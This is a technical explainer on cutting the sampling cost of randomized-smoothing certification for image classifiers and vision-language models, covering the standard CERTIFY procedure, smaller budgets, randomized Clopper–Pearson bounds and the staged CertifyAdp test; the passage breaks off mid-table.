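# Reducing the sampling cost of randomized-smoothing certification

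## Why certifying one input takes 100,000 runs of the network

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that no small change to an input can change a classifier's answer. Given a photograph that a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually compute an adversarial perturbation, a change too faint for a person to see that makes the network return a different class. Stronger attacks have broken many of the proposed defences. A certified defence guarantees mathematically that no perturbation within a stated distance of the input can change the classifier's answer.

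Most certified defences reason about the network's internals, and in 2019 none of these could handle a network large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, handled one by treating the network as a black box. They ran it on 100,000 copies of a photograph, each with different random noise added, and derived a guarantee from how often each class came up. Lécuyer and colleagues had introduced the idea shortly before, with a weaker guarantee. The 2019 method is still the usual point of comparison, and researchers keep looking for ways to use fewer runs because the method takes so much computation.

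### From noisy answers to a certified radius

Randomized smoothing uses two classifiers. The base classifier is the ordinary network, which runs on noisy copies of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often under this noise. The noise is Gaussian and adds a separate random number to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the noise level. A noise sample is one noisy copy together with the base classifier's run on it.

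Write p_A for the top-class probability, the true probability that the base classifier returns the most common class under noise, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Length means Euclidean distance over all the pixels. Pixel values are scaled so that 255 brightness steps equal 1.0, so a perturbation of length 1.0 could shift one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

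In practice almost everyone replaces p_B by 1 − p_A, the most it could possibly be, and the formula shrinks to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose we know only that the base classifier returns the top class with probability p under noise centred on the input. Of all the classifiers that fit this description, the one most vulnerable to a shift δ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it returns the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. This probability is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so every classifier that fits the description keeps its smoothed answer within radius R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same class probabilities would change its smoothed answer, so R is the largest radius that can be certified from the class probabilities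 alone.

Replacing p_B by 1 − p_A can shrink the certified radius. If the top class has probability 0.6 and no other class exceeds 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ and the short one gives 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues used the short formula because they observed that the remaining probability usually goes to one runner-up class, in which case the two formulas nearly agree. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recovers part of the difference by bounding several classes at once, without extra network runs.

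The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, but one that performs poorly under noise will have a small p_A and a negligible certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) tested the method at σ = 0.5 on ImageNet networks trained with and without noisy images. The smoothed classifier was right on 56.5% of images with noisy training and 0.4% without it. For this reason, base classifiers in this field are nearly always trained on noisy data.

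### The standard procedure

The formula depends on p_A, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from noise samples. The standard procedure, which Cohen and colleagues named CERTIFY, counts the network's predictions on these samples and turns the counts into a certificate that is wrong with probability at most α, the failure probability, usually 0.001.

The procedure starts with a small batch of pilot samples, usually 100, and picks the most common class as its guess at the top class. It then discards the pilot samples, draws a fresh batch of n samples (the sample budget, usually 100,000), and counts how many return the chosen class. Reusing the pilot samples would bias the estimate upward, because the class that came up most often was probably helped by chance. Fresh samples avoid this bias because the class is fixed before they are counted.

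If 80% of the samples return the chosen class, p_A is probably near 0.8, but it could be a little lower, and a certificate based on an overestimate would be false. The procedure therefore uses the count to compute a lower bound on p_A with the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934. For k successes in n samples, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or more successes is exactly α. For any smaller p, that chance would be below α. The bound equals the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which statistical software computes in one call.

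If the lower bound on p_A exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the certified radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise it abstains and returns no certificate.

Suppose σ = 0.5, the pilot samples favour "cat", and 80,000 of the 100,000 fresh samples also return "cat". The Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 is 0.796. Φ⁻¹(0.796) is about 0.828, and multiplying by σ gives a certified radius of 0.414, enough to cover a shift of 10 brightness steps in each of 100 pixels. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.8, the radius would be 0.421, so the uncertainty reduces it by less than 2%. The radius also varies slightly from run to run. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* that the count follows a binomial distribution, so p_A, n and α determine the probability of every radius that the procedure can report. For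 this input, the count typically varies by about 126, which changes the radius by about 0.002.

Suppose the pilot samples had picked the wrong class, say "fox", whose true probability is 0.15. About 15,000 of the 100,000 fresh samples would be classified as "fox", the bound would be far below one half, and the procedure would abstain. A bad guess therefore wastes the samples but almost never produces a false certificate, which is why 100 pilot samples are enough.

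### Why the budget is so large

For most values of p_A, the gap between the observed share and the lower bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, n. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives the width as roughly √(p(1−p)·log(1/α)/n), so ten times as many samples narrow the gap only by a factor of about three. The second column below shows this for the "cat" input, assuming that 80% of the samples return the class at every budget.

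| Sample budget n | Lower bound if 80% of samples agree | Lower bound if all samples agree | Largest radius the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.654 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.758 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.787 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.796 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

(All values use α = 0.001.)

With a small budget, the procedure also abstains when p_A is only slightly above one half. Raising the lower bound on p_A above one half takes 66 agreeing samples out of 100, or about 50,490 out of 100,000. An input whose p_A is 0.55 will therefore nearly always fail with 100 samples and pass with 100,000, though its certified radius will be tiny.

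The last two columns of the table show a harder limit, which applies even when the base classifier returns the same class on every noisy copy. In that case p_A is 1 and the true radius is infinite, but n successes in n samples cannot establish this, because a classifier with a top-class probability p slightly below 1 would produce the same result with probability pⁿ. The samples rule out only values of p for which pⁿ is below α, so the lower bound on p_A cannot exceed α^(1/n), and the certified radius cannot exceed σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). Better statistics will not raise this cap by much, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are already the shortest among deterministic ones, as Voráček notes.

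Near p_A = 1, the gap between the lower bound on p_A and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but Φ⁻¹ grows so slowly as the gap closes that the maximum certified radius barely increases. Cohen and colleagues estimated that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 10⁵ samples, but their formula gives about 218,000, and about 24 million for 5σ.

The cap on the certified radius is visible in published results. At σ = 0.5, the largest radius that the standard sample budget can certify is about 1.9. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results at that noise level, 29% of images are certified at radius 1.5 and none at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the σ = 0.25 classifier goes from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at 1.0, and the cap there is 0.95. These drops to zero come from the limited number of samples, not from a sudden loss of robustness between those radii. Raising σ allows larger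 radii without more samples, since the cap scales with σ, but heavier noise reduces accuracy. In the same ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier was right on 57% of images at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

The number of samples required, n, depends only weakly on the failure probability α. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a rival kind of certification that needs no sampling, objects that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering α would require significantly more samples. The first objection is fair for some uses, but the increase in samples is modest because n grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the n needed to keep the same cap on the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues likewise found their certified accuracies fairly insensitive to α.

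### What 100,000 runs cost

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network, and 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network on a consumer graphics card. They certified 500 ImageNet images, which took about 15 hours for each noise level. The full validation set of 50,000 images would have taken two months.

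Certification is still slow on newer hardware. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, because their base classifier, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, is heavier than a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, again with a 110-layer network, they measured 9.8 seconds. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 seconds per ImageNet image for the standard procedure, but with four V100 processors working in parallel. That is about 108 processor-seconds, close to the 2019 figure. Small devices take much longer. For a CIFAR-10 image, Lin and colleagues needed 92 seconds with the 110-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a palm-sized board for robotics, and more than eleven minutes on a Raspberry Pi 4 with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small.

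Nearly all of this time goes into running the base classifier. Generating noise and computing the Clopper–Pearson bound add almost nothing, so the computation needed for a certificate is the number of samples times the computation for one forward pass (one run of the network). Counting passes is therefore the fairest way to compare methods across hardware. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper otherwise sceptical of certified defences, note in the method's favour that the passes are independent and can be split across all available processors. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of passes or the total computation.

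Almost all of the computation in certification goes to finding the radius, and predicting a class without one takes far less. Cohen and colleagues' prediction routine took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 samples and abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 samples and on 1% with 10,000.

*LipNeXt* notes that the computation needed for sampling has confined most evaluations to subsets of at most 1,000 images. Some evaluations also use fewer samples per input. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap* tested 500 ImageNet and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 samples each instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.20σ.

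### Soundness, certified accuracy and average certified radius

A faster procedure is useful only if it is still sound, meaning that it issues a wrong certificate with probability at most the stated α. The standard procedure is sound because, with probability at least 1 − α, the Clopper–Pearson bound is at or below the true probability of the chosen class. If such a bound exceeds one half, the chosen class must be the top class, because no other class can also have a probability above one half, and the radius formula applies. If the pilot samples picked a wrong class, its true probability is at most one half, so the bound can exceed one half only by being too high, which happens with probability at most α. Soundness describes the procedure over its random draws, and any single certificate is either true or false. Abstaining does not violate soundness, however often it happens.

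A sound certificate doesn't guarantee that the class is right. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. The standard procedure would certify every input at a radius of about 0.67σ, even though the classifier would be useless. They add that an already manipulated image can be certified for the wrong class.

The usual score, certified accuracy at radius r, is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues report 49% on ImageNet at r = 0.5. This figure is approximate because each certificate could be false with probability up to 0.001, so they also give a correction that turns the measured share into a lower bound on the true one. For 49% of 500 images, at 99.9% confidence, the corrected figure is about 48%. Most authors reasonably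 skip this correction.

The other common score is the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrong or abstained inputs counted as zero. The best ACRs that Horváth and colleagues reached in 2021 were 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. ACR depends on the sampling budget because the cap on the radius lowers the radii of the inputs that would contribute the most. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) also reject ACR as a measure of robustness for other reasons in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*.

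### Deciding a radius and measuring one

Certified accuracy at one radius and ACR ask different things of the samples, and the difference governs how much anyone can save.

Scoring certified accuracy at a single radius r only requires deciding whether the certificate holds at r, which it does if p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ). For the "cat" input with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, this threshold is 0.691. In the table, the bound after 1,000 samples is 0.758, which is already above the threshold, so the other 99,000 samples don't change the answer. Voráček gives a similar example, in which the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4. A thousand samples then give the wrong answer about twice in a billion tries. More samples are needed when p_A is closer to the threshold. At r = 0.42, the threshold for the "cat" input is 0.7995. The true p_A is 0.8, so the certificate would hold, but proving it would take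 millions of samples.

Measuring the largest certifiable radius, which ACR and a full curve of certified accuracy both require, has no such natural stopping point. Each further sample tightens the bound a little, so the reported radius keeps rising slowly as long as sampling continues. Voráček considers the decision task far more common in the robustness literature, but ACR has become a widely used measure of progress, so many papers need the radius itself.

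The standard procedure treats both tasks alike and uses its full sample budget either way. Voráček describes two problems with this. Ten samples may be enough to show that an input has no chance of being certified at the chosen radius, but the procedure still draws the remaining 99,990. Or 100,000 samples may be slightly too few, and the researcher can't simply draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the whole allowed failure probability.

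## One smaller budget for every input

The simplest way to save samples is to lower n for every input, say from 100,000 to 1,000, and leave the rest of the standard procedure unchanged. The certificates stay sound at any n, but the certified radii get smaller. Seferis, Kollias and Burton (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?*, reported that the average certified radius does not fall by much even when n shrinks by a factor of 100 or more. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, published a formula for the loss along with measurements.

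### A formula for the loss

The Clopper–Pearson bound has no simple closed formula, so the 2024 paper replaces it with a normal approximation. On average, the bound after n samples is about

p_A − z·√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n),

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. For the "cat" input, with p_A = 0.8 and n = 1,000, this gives 0.758, which agrees with the exact bound to three decimals. The approximation serves only to forecast the radius. The certificates themselves still use the exact bound.

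The expected radius is then σ·Φ⁻¹ of this average bound. To get a usable expression, Seferis and colleagues substituted a 1982 approximation of Φ⁻¹ by Haim Shore, (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135)/0.1975, and kept only the terms of first order in 1/√n. The share of the true radius that survives a budget of n comes out as

1 − c·z/√n,

where c depends on p_A but not on σ. They found that c is nearly constant, at about 1.64, when p_A is above 0.8.

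Going from one input to a whole test set requires knowing how p_A is distributed over the inputs. The histograms in the 2024 paper, made with 100,000 samples per input, don't fit any standard distribution, but in all of them most inputs had a p_A close to 1. The paper therefore works out two simplified cases. If every p_A is above 0.8, c is 1.64 for the average too, and if p_A is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1, c is 2.

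With c = 1.64, the formula predicts that the average certified radius reaches 98% of its ideal value at n = 100,000, 95% at 10,000, 83% at 1,000 and 46% at 100. A hundredfold cut in n therefore reduces the radius by 16% when starting from 100,000 but by 51% when starting from 10,000. The paper's abstract puts the loss at about 20% for a cut of "one or two orders of magnitude", which is fair for the first case and far too optimistic for the second.

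The assumption about the spread is false as stated, but the error is mostly harmless. Sun and colleagues found that for 20% to 50% of CIFAR-10 images, the base classifier gives the correct class less than half the time. Those images have a certified radius of zero at every budget, so they don't affect the ratio. Treating c as a constant is a bigger problem. The paper's expression for c gives 1.7 at p_A = 0.8, 1.3 at 0.95 and 1.6 at 0.99, but 2.8 at 0.999 and 5.5 at 0.9999, and c keeps growing as p_A approaches 1. The formula is therefore least reliable for the inputs with the largest radii.

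The same approximation bounds the loss in certified accuracy. An input is no longer certified at radius r if its p_A exceeds the threshold Φ(r/σ) by less than the gap between p_A and its lower bound. That gap is at most z/(2√n), so if p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the share of inputs lost is at most z/√n. This is about 10 percentage points at n = 1,000 and 1 point at n = 100,000.

Seferis and colleagues also suggest inverting the formula after a small batch to find the p_A that would explain the observed radius, then using that p_A to forecast the radius for a much larger n. If the forecast falls short of the required radius even with infinitely many samples, there is no point in continuing. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting samples, but the forecast is not a certificate, and anyone who continues has to account for the earlier test.

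### The measured loss

To check the formula, the 2024 paper used the networks that Cohen and colleagues released, on every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet validation image. The table gives the average certified radius at three of the paper's budgets.

| Dataset and σ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Share kept at 1,000 | Share kept at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 | 81% | 51% |
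| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 | 83% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 86% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 | 87% | 55% |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 | 70% | 44% |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 | 82% | 44% |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 | 76% | 49% |

(Shares are relative to the n = 10,000 column.)

The formula predicts shares of 88% and 49%, so it does well on CIFAR-10. The loss there is not independent of σ, as the paper describes it, but shrinks steadily as σ grows, from 19% to 13% for the tenfold cut. The loss is probably larger at low σ because less noise leaves more inputs with p_A close to 1, where c is large.

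The ImageNet rows look worse, and I would be careful with them if I were quoting them as a tenfold cut.

According to the paper's text, the ImageNet loss comes from going from 100,000 samples to 100, but the largest budget in its table is 10,000. The last ImageNet column probably belongs to n = 100,000, because at σ = 0.25 the average radius rises by 43% between the last two budgets. A tenfold increase in samples adds only 30% to the radius of an input on which every run agrees, and less for inputs with p_A between 0.7 and 0.99. The value 0.602 also looks like a misprint, since it is 28% above the value at 500 samples, while the other two rows rise by 10% or 11% over the same step.

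The published version of the 2024 paper's procedure uses the same batch to pick the top class and count its successes, with no pilot samples. With n = 100, a separate pilot batch of 100 would double the computation. Reusing the batch has little effect on soundness because only a class with more than half of the votes can receive a certificate, so the failure probability at most doubles.

### Which inputs lose most

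The loss from a smaller budget varies between inputs, which an average doesn't show. The table below compares two budgets for three inputs, using the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 and assuming that the observed share of agreeing samples equals p_A. The exception is p_A = 0.9999 with n = 1,000, where the assumption is that all samples agree, which happens 90% of the time.

| p_A | True radius | Radius at n = 1,000 | Radius at n = 100,000 | Loss from the smaller budget |
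|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.52σ | 0.39σ | 0.51σ | 23% |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.11σ | 1.26σ | 12% |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 2.46σ | 3.49σ | 29% |

The formula with c = 1.64 predicts a loss of 16% for all three inputs. The input with p_A = 0.7 loses more because its radius is small, so a modest error in the probability removes a large part of it. If p_A is closer to one half, an input can lose its whole certificate under the smaller budget.

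At p_A = 0.9999, the radius shrinks because 1,000 samples cannot certify more than 2.46σ. This input loses more than 1.0σ, while the other two lose 0.12σ and 0.15σ, so inputs like it account for most of the drop in ACR. Certified accuracy at radius σ, however, is the same for these three inputs with either budget.

Because the loss depends on p_A, a smaller budget can also change which of two classifiers has the higher ACR. Sun and colleagues give a toy example with σ = 1 and two equally common classes. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half of the inputs, with p_A = 1. The other is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9. The constant classifier has the higher ACR at n = 50 (0.565 against 0.544), the lower one at n = 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher one again at n = 200 (0.913 against 0.909) and at every larger budget. The margins are small and the example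 is contrived, but it is a good reason to compare ACRs only at equal budgets. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) rejects cutting every input's budget equally, because the radii decline unpredictably, and instead chooses a budget for each input.

### Vision-language models

A smaller budget matters most when each run is slow. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same analysis to models that generate text from an image and a text prompt. It extends the constant 1.64 to any spread of p_A above 0.7, where the 2024 paper required 0.8. This extension is doubtful, since c is 2.5 at p_A = 0.7. The paper also states the loss as a ratio between two finite budgets, which is more useful in practice than a comparison with infinitely many samples.

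Randomized smoothing counts how often a model outputs each class, but a generative model can word the same answer in many ways. Seferis and colleagues therefore pass every reply to a second model, the judge, which assigns it to a class. In content moderation the classes are "harmful" and "harmless", and in robotics they are the robot's possible commands. For open-ended answers, the judge groups replies that mean the same thing. The researchers add noise only to the image and keep the text prompt fixed.

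The judge makes mistakes, so the share q of replies it labels harmless may differ from the true share p. Suppose there are two classes and the judge errs with the same probability ε on both, where ε is below one half. Then q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so subtracting ε from a lower bound on q and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives a lower bound on p. If the bound on q is above one half, the corrected bound is at least as high, so one can use the uncorrected bound for p without knowing ε.

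The argument depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose half of the replies to a noisy image are harmful, and the judge mislabels 20% of those as harmless but never flags a harmless one. It will label 60% of the replies harmless, and with 1,000 samples the procedure will certify "harmless" for an image that has no harmless majority. The certificate always holds for the judge's verdict, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers any base classifier, including a random one, and the model and judge together count as a base classifier.

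The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 as the judge and σ = 0.5. The inputs came from a published set of harmful prompts that attackers had paired with manipulated images. With 100 samples, the average certified radius was about 60% of its value at 1,000 samples and about 50% of its value at 10,000, close to the formula's 56% and 49%. Certified accuracy with 80 to 100 samples was around 10% lower than with 1,000 and 15% lower than with 10,000. The pattern held for a second model, Llama 3.2, and for another set of images. One prompt received no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful replies.

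The model can generate replies to different noisy images in parallel. On four A100 processors, certification took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 samples, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. At that last rate, the standard 100,000 samples would take more than an hour per prompt, so only a small budget is realistic here. The result still falls short of a defended chatbot, because the smoothed system in the moderation experiment returns a verdict instead of a reply, and the certificate doesn't cover changes to the text.

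### A slightly larger radius from the same samples

At any budget, a small part of the lost radius can be recovered without running the network again, because the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative, meaning that it fails less often than α allows. The count of successes can take only n + 1 values, so there are only n + 1 possible bounds, and the failure probability can equal α for at most n + 1 values of p_A. For all other values it is lower.

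Voráček illustrates this with two samples and α = 0.05. The bound is 0, 0.025 or 0.224 after zero, one or two successes. If the true probability is 0.5, the bound cannot exceed it, so none of the allowed 5% chance of failure is used. The same happens with 100,000 samples whenever p_A is above α^(1/n), the highest bound that n samples can give.

The remedy, which Voráček adapts from a 1950 paper by W. L. Stevens, is to add one random number. After counting k successes, draw W uniformly between 0 and 1 and take as the bound the smallest p for which

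P(more than k successes) + W · P(exactly k successes) > α,

with both probabilities computed for n samples and success probability p. If W is 1, this is the ordinary bound for k successes. If W is 0, it is the ordinary bound for k + 1. The randomized bound therefore always lies between the two and is never worse than the ordinary one. A binary search finds it almost instantly.

In the two-sample example with a true probability of 0.5, the randomized bound is too high only if both samples succeed, which has probability 0.25, and W is at most 0.2, so this happens with probability 0.05, exactly the allowed α. Voráček proves that the probability of a bound that is too high equals α for every p_A. Voráček also proves that the randomized bound is optimal, meaning that for any value q below the true p_A, no other valid bound computed from the count is more likely to rule out q. The proof treats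 the bound as a test between two possible values of p_A and applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test.

For most inputs the gain is too small to notice. Going from 80,000 to 80,001 successes for the "cat" input changes the radius by about 0.00002. The gain is noticeable when every sample agrees, at the far end of the curve of certified accuracy against radius. There the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n). With n = 100,000, the median draw of W raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, as much as 11% more samples would. With luckier draws, about 12% of these inputs reach 3.9σ and 2.4% reach 4σ. The curve therefore tapers off instead of dropping straight to zero. Voráček shows this effect on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12.

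The drawback is that the certificate now depends on W, a random number unrelated to the classifier, so two people with identical counts can report different radii for the same input. The radius already varies from run to run in the standard procedure because the noise samples are random. But redrawing the noise takes another 100,000 classifier runs, whereas W can be redrawn without running the classifier again. Anyone who draws W ten times and keeps the best bound raises the failure probability from 0.1% to as much as 1%, and readers can't detect this from the reported radius. The guarantee therefore requires drawing W only once per input, ideally from a random seed published in advance.

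A second problem is that the certified radius can be infinite. If all samples agree and W is at most α, no p satisfies the condition and the bound becomes 1. This happens to one in a thousand inputs whose samples all agree. In a test set with 200 such inputs, the chance of at least one infinite radius is 18%, and a single one makes the ACR infinite. Capping the radius at, say, 4σ solves this without affecting soundness, because lowering a valid bound never makes it invalid.

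## Testing a chosen radius in stages

A fixed budget of 1,000 samples is enough for many inputs and too small for others, and nobody can tell which are which before sampling. CertifyAdp, a procedure by Horváth and colleagues, starts with a small batch and draws more samples only for the inputs that need them. It applies when someone has already chosen a radius r and only wants to know whether the certificate holds there, which means testing whether p_A reaches the threshold Φ(r/σ). On single CIFAR-10 networks, CertifyAdp used 5 to 34 times fewer samples than the standard procedure, and certified accuracy changed by at most two images in 500.

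### Why testing again breaks the guarantee

Suppose p_A lies just below the threshold, so a certificate at r would be unjustified. The standard procedure still issues one with probability up to 0.001. If it abstains and a researcher reruns it with new noise, the rerun has the same probability of issuing an unjustified certificate. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one can reach 63%. A reader who sees only the successful attempt can't tell that anything went wrong.

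Adding samples to the old ones and testing the larger total, which statisticians call peeking, has the same defect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated a trial comparing two groups of pupils that did not differ. A single test at the 5% level, with 1,000 pupils per group, gave a false positive in 5.1% of the simulated trials. Testing at 100 points, from 10 pupils per group up to 1,000, gave at least one false positive in 37.6% of them. The second figure depends on the number and spacing of the tests. With no limit on the sample size, the error rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on A/B tests.

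The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing the failure probability α equally among the s planned tests, so each is allowed α/s. The chance that any of them fails is then at most α, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their separate probabilities. With four tests and α = 0.001, each test gets 0.00025. If each test used 0.001 instead, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 0.004.

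The researcher has to fix the number of tests before sampling starts. If the allowed failure probability is divided among four tests, none is left for a fifth.

### The procedure

CertifyAdp needs a list of s stage sizes, each usually much larger than the one before, and two error probabilities. One is the usual α. The other, β, limits the chance of giving up too early. Horváth and colleagues recommend stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples and set both probabilities to 0.001. For each input, the procedure runs as follows:

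1. Draw 100 pilot samples and pick the most common class, as in the standard procedure.
2. Draw the first stage's samples, count how many return that class, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A with failure probability α/s. If the bound reaches the threshold, return the class as certified at radius r.
3. Otherwise, compute an upper bound on p_A from the same count, with failure probability β/(s − 1). If even the upper bound is below the threshold, give up and abstain.
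4. If the threshold lies between the two bounds, discard the count and repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh samples at the next stage. After the last stage, abstain.

The divisor for β is s − 1 because an input that fails the last stage gets no certificate whatever its upper bound.

When the guess from the pilot samples is bad, this procedure uses far fewer samples than the standard one. If the guess is "fox" and only 15% of the next 100 samples agree, the upper bound is far below any useful threshold, and the procedure stops after 200 samples in total instead of 100,100.

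### What the theorem guarantees

Horváth and colleagues prove that when CertifyAdp returns a class, the smoothed classifier keeps that answer within radius r with confidence of at least 1 − α. The standard procedure gives the same soundness guarantee, which for CertifyAdp follows directly from the Bonferroni correction.

The procedure abstains before the last stage only when the samples show, with confidence at least 1 − β, that p_A is too small to justify the radius r. Even then, the smoothed classifier may resist every perturbation of length r, because the radius formula assumes the worst base classifier with that p_A.

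The remaining property concerns the largest radius that the procedure can certify. Dividing α by s lowers the cap that applies when every sample agrees, because the highest possible lower bound becomes (α/s)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n). A larger last stage makes up for it. Setting the cap for the last stage equal to the cap for a standard budget of n gives

(α/s)^(1/n_s) = α^(1/n), so n_s = n · (1 + ln s / ln(1/α)).

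For n = 100,000, s = 4 and α = 0.001, the fraction is 1.386/6.908, or 0.2007, so the last stage needs 120,069 samples. Horváth and colleagues use 120,000, which is 69 short but makes no practical difference. The size of the last stage grows with the logarithm of s, so ten stages would need only 133,333 samples in the last one.

The theorem guarantees only that the cap stays the same. For an input with p_A near 0.84, the bound after 120,000 samples at α/4 is about 3% further from the observed share than the standard bound. Matching the standard bound would take about 127,000 samples. This loss is negligible, but an input very close to the threshold can pass the standard procedure slightly more often than the staged one.

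A wrong early stop makes the procedure abstain on an input it should have certified, which doesn't affect soundness. At the recommended β, this happens to fewer than one in a thousand such inputs. A user who cares more about speed can raise β without weakening any certificate, because the certificates' confidence level depends only on α. Raising α would also save samples, but it would weaken every certificate.

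### Two radii worked through

With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.25 equals σ, so p_A has to reach Φ(1) = 0.841. A radius of 0.75 equals 3σ, so p_A has to reach Φ(3) = 0.99865. The table gives the number of agreeing samples at which each of the four recommended stages certifies or gives up, computed from the Clopper–Pearson bounds.

| Stage size | Radius 0.25: certify at | Radius 0.25: give up at | Radius 0.75: certify at | Radius 0.75: give up at |
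|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 or more | 70 or fewer | impossible | 96 or fewer |
| 1,000 | 881 or more | 800 or fewer | impossible | 992 or fewer |
| 10,000 | 8,540 or more | 8,287 or fewer | 9,998 or more | 9,971 or fewer |
| 120,000 | 101,402 or more | any lower count | 119,881 or more | any lower count |

At radius 0.25, 100 samples are enough to certify or drop most inputs. An input with p_A = 0.99 is certified at the first stage more than 99% of the time, using 200 samples including the pilot batch. An input with p_A = 0.6 cannot be certified at this radius, and the procedure drops it at the first stage about 98% of the time. An input with p_A = 0.9 usually goes on to the second stage, because 90 agreeing samples out of 100 are too few to certify it and too many to drop it. The second stage certifies it about 98% of the time. The correction raises the number of agreeing samples needed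 at the first stage only from 95 to 96.

Radius 0.75 is different because the first two stages are too small to certify it. At failure probability 0.00025, the lower bound is 0.920 if all 100 samples agree and 0.9917 if all 1,000 agree, both below the required 0.99865. With 10,000 samples, the highest possible bound is 0.99917, which passes the threshold, but an input can have at most two disagreeing samples and still be certified at that stage. The first two stages are still worth running because they can reject an input, but every input certified at this radius uses at least 11,200 samples, so the saving on those inputs cannot exceed a factor of about nine.

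Inputs just above a threshold use many samples and often receive no certificate. With p_A = 0.999, a certificate at radius 0.75 would be justified, but the input is almost never certified at the third stage and is certified at the last stage only about half the time. The total is 131,200 samples, 31% more than the standard procedure would use for about the same chance of success.

### The measured saving

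Horváth and colleagues measured the average saving in samples by running CertifyAdp on 500 CIFAR-10 images with single 110-layer networks and σ = 0.25. They trained one network on images with ordinary Gaussian noise and another with consistency training, which rewards a network for giving the same answer on different noisy copies of an image. The table shows the share of inputs settled at each stage, whether by a certificate or by abstaining. The average number of samples per input is calculated from these shares and includes the pilot samples.

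| Radius and training | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 | Average samples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
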